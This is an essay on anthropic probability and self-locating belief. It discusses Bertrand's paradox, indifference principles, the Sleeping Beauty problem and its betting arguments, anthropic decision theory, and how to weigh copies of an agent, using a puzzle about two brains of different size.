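Equal credence might be a basic principle of reason, regardless of how it affects your bets, but it can give different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone drops a needle onto a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If you give equal credence to every angle between the needle and the cracks, the probability that it lands across a crack is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. If you give equal credence to every distance it could span across the boards, the probability is 50%. This difficulty is known as Bertrand's paradox.

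You can settle this by finding out how people drop the needle. If they don't aim, every angle is about equally likely, so 64% is correct. If they aim at the cracks, neither answer may be right. Adlam thinks indifference works in daily life because the divisions that feel natural often match the symmetries of the process that produces the result. With copies, you could equally well divide by observer or by gram of brain, and there is no process to examine to find out which is right. Elga's rule does specify a division, one share per observer, but that doesn't make it correct, since a rule that always gives each side of a die an equal share is just as specific and is wrong about loaded dice.

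David Builes argues that if you favour one copy, the other copy will make the same mistake in reverse, so you will disagree with someone who has the same evidence. Adlam answers that this disagreement shows irrationality only if there is one right credence for both. She adds that if consciousness alone justified giving each observer an equal share of credence, physicalists would have to explain why a rule of reason refers to something they can't define in physical terms.

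Some everyday cases count against her, including one that Elga credits to Robert Stalnaker. On most nights you wake at 3 a.m. and again at 4 a.m., and each time you have forgotten any earlier waking. One night you wake and wonder which time it is. If you wake at both times that night, nothing assigns "this waking" to one of them, so your uncertainty should be pure. Yet 99% confidence that it is four o'clock would seem unreasonable, and it's hard to believe that this is only because we are used to alarm clocks.

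Adlam's view also involves an abrupt jump. If you know that none of the thousand observers you could be is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If exactly one of them is, she thinks any credence is permissible. She defends the jump by saying that in the first case you also know that your experiences are incompatible with being simulated, while in the second you know that they are compatible, and the 999 real people don't change that. This explains how certainty can come from ordinary evidence, but it still doesn't seem reasonable to be nearly sure that you are the one simulation in a thousand.

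### Testing a theory and a distribution together

The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki treat the credences as an assumption to test, instead of a requirement of reason. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2010), they pair a physical theory $T$ with a distribution $\xi$ over the observers who, for all you know, might be you. If observer $i$ has the share $\xi_i$, the pair predicts that you will see some result $D$ with probability

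$$P(D \mid T, \xi) = \sum_i \xi_i \, P(i \text{ sees } D \mid T).$$

You assign a credence in advance to each pair of a theory and a distribution over observers, and revise it when you see the result. A cosmologist who assumes that humans are typical observers has chosen an even distribution. If the prediction fails, either the distribution or the theory may be wrong.

Elga's interview with Carroll includes an example of this. According to theory A, one person wakes, and a fair coin determines whether the room is red or green. According to theory B, one person wakes in a red room and a hundred wake in green rooms.

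| Theory and distribution | Chance that you see red | Chance that you see green |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, equal shares | 1/101 | 100/101 |
| B, half the total for the red room | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If you see red, A does about fifty times better than B with equal shares. But B does as well as A if you give half of the total to the person in the red room. So an observation can count heavily against a theory paired with one distribution without refuting the theory. The test means little unless you have reasons for preferring some distributions before you look, because otherwise you can keep any theory that contains at least one person who sees what you see.

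Carroll asks, without using a distribution, how probable it is on each theory that at least one observer has exactly your data. On theory B, it's certain that somebody sees red and somebody sees green, while on theory A, whichever colour you see had a chance of 1/2. If you start with equal credence in the two theories, your credence in B rises to 2/3 either way. Elga liked that adding more green rooms doesn't change this. But if you know beforehand that your credence in B will rise to 2/3 whatever you see, it's unclear why you should wait until you open your eyes to raise it, and looking at the room doesn't seem to test anything.

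Adlam's advice leads to the same figure here. She thinks you should first distribute your credence over whole possible worlds, then divide each world's share among its observers however you like. Purely self-locating information shouldn't move credence between worlds. Seeing green eliminates the A-world with a red room, which had credence 1/4. That leaves 1/4 for the A-world with a green room and 1/2 for B. *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* uses a Dutch book argument against rules of this general kind. The argument tries to show that an agent who follows such a rule will accept bets at different times that together guarantee a loss.

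Adlam's advice causes a problem in Bostrom's example of the background radiation. Somebody gets each reading whatever the true temperature is, so no reading can favour one temperature over another. Hartle and Srednicki can avoid this by assigning a low credence to being one of the people with faulty instruments. Adlam accepts that pure credences shouldn't decide between physical theories, and leaves open whether physicists could restate such arguments using superficial credences.

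Neither approach settles the two brains' credences. They agree about the physics, so only the distribution is in question, and the two readings in the mirror support different distributions.

### Sleeping Beauty's tickets

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga credits to Arnold Zuboff, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

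"Thirders" say her credence in heads should be 1/3. Suppose the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking. If they tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and they haven't tossed it yet. The news only ruled out "tails and Tuesday", so it shouldn't have changed how she compares "heads and Monday" with "tails and Monday", and these must have been equally likely before she heard it. By Elga's rule, "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" were equally likely too, so she should have given each of the three possibilities a credence of 1/3.

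"Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. But if she divides the other half equally between the two tails wakings, learning that it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet. A third group says 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, and rejects the rule about comparing the two Monday possibilities. Adlam thinks her own view supports this last answer.

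Betting seems to offer a way to decide. Suppose she can buy a ticket at each waking that costs $x$ and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. After heads she loses $x$, and after tails she gains $1-x$ twice. On average she breaks even when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) = 0,$$

which gives $x = 2/3$. If the researchers honour only one ticket per experiment, and refund the other, the 2 disappears and the break-even price is 1/2.

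The two prices don't conflict. With two tickets after tails, you can lose money at prices above 2/3 even if you are certain that the coin is fair. In a comment on mako yass's post, however, gwillen took the two prices to mean that the probability isn't uniquely defined, arguing that a probability is a claim about which bets you would take and that the rules of the bet determine this.

We also can't infer what she believes from the prices. A thirder who considers only the ticket in her hand will pay up to 2/3. A halfer who realises that she'll make the same choice at both wakings counts the winnings on tails twice, so she will also pay up to 2/3. But a thirder who counts them twice will pay up to 4/5. At a price of 0.75 she loses an average of 0.125 per experiment, because she has counted the extra waking twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings.

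Vincent Conitzer, who invented the virtual reality cases, has a general result about games like this. Call a game additive if the total payout is just the sum of what she earns at each waking. He showed that in every additive game, a thirder who considers only the effects of her present choice gets the highest expected total, judged from Sunday, whereas a halfer who reasons in the same way sometimes doesn't. This isn't surprising, since

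$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2t = \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}h + \tfrac{2}{3}t\right),$$

where $h$ and $t$ are what a choice earns at a waking after heads and after tails. Whatever maximises one side maximises the other.

Conitzer cautioned that the result doesn't necessarily settle what she should believe. The result depends on how she makes decisions, as the halfer with linked choices shows, and on judging the outcome from Sunday, when she had no doubt about what day it was. It also doesn't cover games that aren't additive. Suppose that after tails she wins 10 only if she presses a button at both wakings, and each press costs 1. If she assumes she won't press it at the other waking, she has no reason to press it now, whatever her credence in tails.

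### Linked decisions

An agent using Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory doesn't need a probability of being one person or another. For each option, it considers what would happen if everyone in exactly its position made the same choice, then compares the results by its own values. The coin still has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads.

To see how values matter, suppose one woman is created if the coin lands heads, and two identical women in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each woman can buy the ticket that pays 1 on tails.

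| What each woman cares about | Result after heads | Result after tails | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total of everyone's winnings | $-x$ | $2(1-x)$ | 2/3 |
| The average of everyone's winnings | $-x$ | $1-x$ | 1/2 |
| Her own winnings | $-x$ | $1-x$ | 1/2 |

A Sleeping Beauty who cares about the total acts like a thirder, and one who cares about the average acts like a halfer. Belrose recommended Armstrong's work to mako yass as a way of "deflating" anthropic probabilities. On this view, people who disagree about Sleeping Beauty may have the same information but different values.

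The figure for the selfish woman is the most disputable. It weights the results by the coin's chance of 1/2, but a selfish thirder would put her chance of being in a tails world at 2/3 on waking, and would pay up to 2/3. Armstrong avoids this question by treating the choice as a policy for everyone in her position, but a selfish person might not think of it that way.

The theory has to specify which things count as being in the agent's position. Two robots that run the same program do, but it's less clear whether a machine does if it perfectly predicts a robot's choice without running the program. Some decision theorists would treat the prediction as another instance of the robot, since the robot's choice determines both the prediction and the robot's action. They like the simplicity of a theory in which the links between decisions also settle who counts. A theory that instead requires a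 list of conscious beings depends on an account of consciousness that nobody has. They also argue that a robot with anthropic credences and a robot with a caring measure could run equivalent code, and would then differ only in how the code is described.

Critics reply that a predictor might work from a few general facts about you and have no experiences. They would rather leave a placeholder in the theory for whichever account of consciousness turns out to be right. They also point out that links are too easy to find. If you learn that a box will give the same answer as you, your answer and the box's are linked, even if the box only ever prints "true". You could link a second person, in an entirely different situation, to the same box. If links were enough, the box would have both people's experiences.

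The box is a strong objection to using links to decide who has a point of view. The link depends on what you know about the box, so who counts would also depend on what you know, much as jollybard thought. Under a theory of linked decisions, you can still use such links to work out what your choice affects. But to calculate a total or an average, you also have to know whose winnings to include, and something your choice affects may not have winnings or losses of its own.

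### When values mention "I"

In the last row of the table, the selfish woman doesn't need to know which woman she is, because after tails both gain the same amount. But the two brains in mako yass's puzzle have different fates. Suppose the heavy brain is about to spend a day in the cold and the triple brain a day in the heat, and each can take either a coat or a bottle of water. They have the same information and think alike, so they make the same choice, and one of them will suffer.

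If the two brains' decisions are linked, a selfish brain can choose only between "coat for both" and "water for both". It wants to know which policy protects *it*, and Armstrong's theory can't answer that unless the brain adds a credence about which brain it is or agrees to care about both. The theory's selfish version worked in the coin case only because everyone in the same world had the same result.

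In the passage that mako yass cut from the post, agents whose goals can't mention "I" serve whoever matters most. mako yass compared them with a Sleeping Beauty who has a credence about which day it is but ignores it when she bets, because she wants the best total over all the days.

Suppose we drop "I" from the question, and both brains want to minimise the total harm to the two of them. Neither has to ask which one it is, but they still can't choose between a coat and water without deciding how much each system counts. A day in the cold without a coat does 12 units of harm, and a day in the heat without water does 10. If each body counts once, both should take a coat. If each processor counts once, the heat does 30 units of harm and both should take water. If harm counts in proportion to mass, the cold does 24 units and the heat still does 10, so both should take a coat.

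So dropping "I" removes the self-locating credence and leaves the weights. In a later comment, mako yass gave the example of a person who imagines that one eternal actor plays every part in the world, and who tries to act fairly towards all the parts. That person has no reason to ask "which one am I?" but still needs to count and weigh the observers.

In a comment that started much of the argument under the post, Dagon called the probability of being the heavier brain "undefined" because it depends on what the belief is for. Dagon asked what future evidence would settle any bets about it. mako yass answered that the post had described a well-specified decision, and later told gwillen that the need to know one's position rules out cases like Sleeping Beauty. mako yass was also open to such probabilities having no definite value, but didn't know how to tell them apart from ordinary ones.

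mako yass is right that the brains face a real decision that no change in the betting rules can take away. The coat is useless in the heat however anybody settles the bets. But Dagon's question about evidence still stands, because the mirror can't show which credence they should both have had beforehand.

### All your copies at once

Brian Tomasik rejected much of his essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* in a 2015 update. The essay had used a version of Elga's rule, on which you should divide your credence equally among all the agents you can't distinguish from yourself. Tomasik came to think that this makes no sense if they all run the same algorithm.

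"You" can refer to the matter in one particular computer or to the algorithm that many computers run. When you make a choice, all of those computers carry it out, so Tomasik thinks you should identify with the algorithm when making decisions. You are then all of your copies, so you have no credence to divide among them. Each chunk of matter is still in one place or another, but he thinks its location is irrelevant to the algorithm.

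Tomasik applies this idea to Bostrom's freak observers, who get a wrong reading of the background radiation. If your reading is 2.7 K, you don't have to work out whether you are one of them, because on Tomasik's view you are both the freak copies and the normal ones. He concludes that you should act as if the temperature is 2.7 K, since the normal copies can do useful work with that belief, while the freak copies soon vanish and lose little by being wrong. He treats Boltzmann brains the same way.

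This gives a reason to *act* on the reading, but it doesn't explain why the reading is evidence. It also assumes that you want to do as much good as possible across all your copies. A selfish agent could make the same assumption only by treating every copy's interests as its own. In the coat and water case, such an agent knows it will be too cold in one body or too hot in the other, and still has to decide which is worse for it overall.

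In another of Tomasik's puzzles, 100 computers run algorithm A and two run algorithm B, and neither algorithm can tell which it is. This uncertainty is possible because A and B aren't copies of each other. You could give each algorithm a credence of 1/2 and then give fifty times as much weight to what is good if you are A, because A's choices take effect on fifty times as many computers. Or you could set your credences by counting computers, which makes you fifty times as confident that you are A. If you do both, you count the copies twice, like the thirder who paid too much for her ticket, and A influences your decision 2,500 times as much as B. Tomasik doesn't know which credences are right.

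The triple brain makes the puzzle harder because you can't count copies without first knowing how many computers there are. If algorithm A ran on a single triple brain and B on a single ordinary one, A's choices would take effect in three processors but move only one body.
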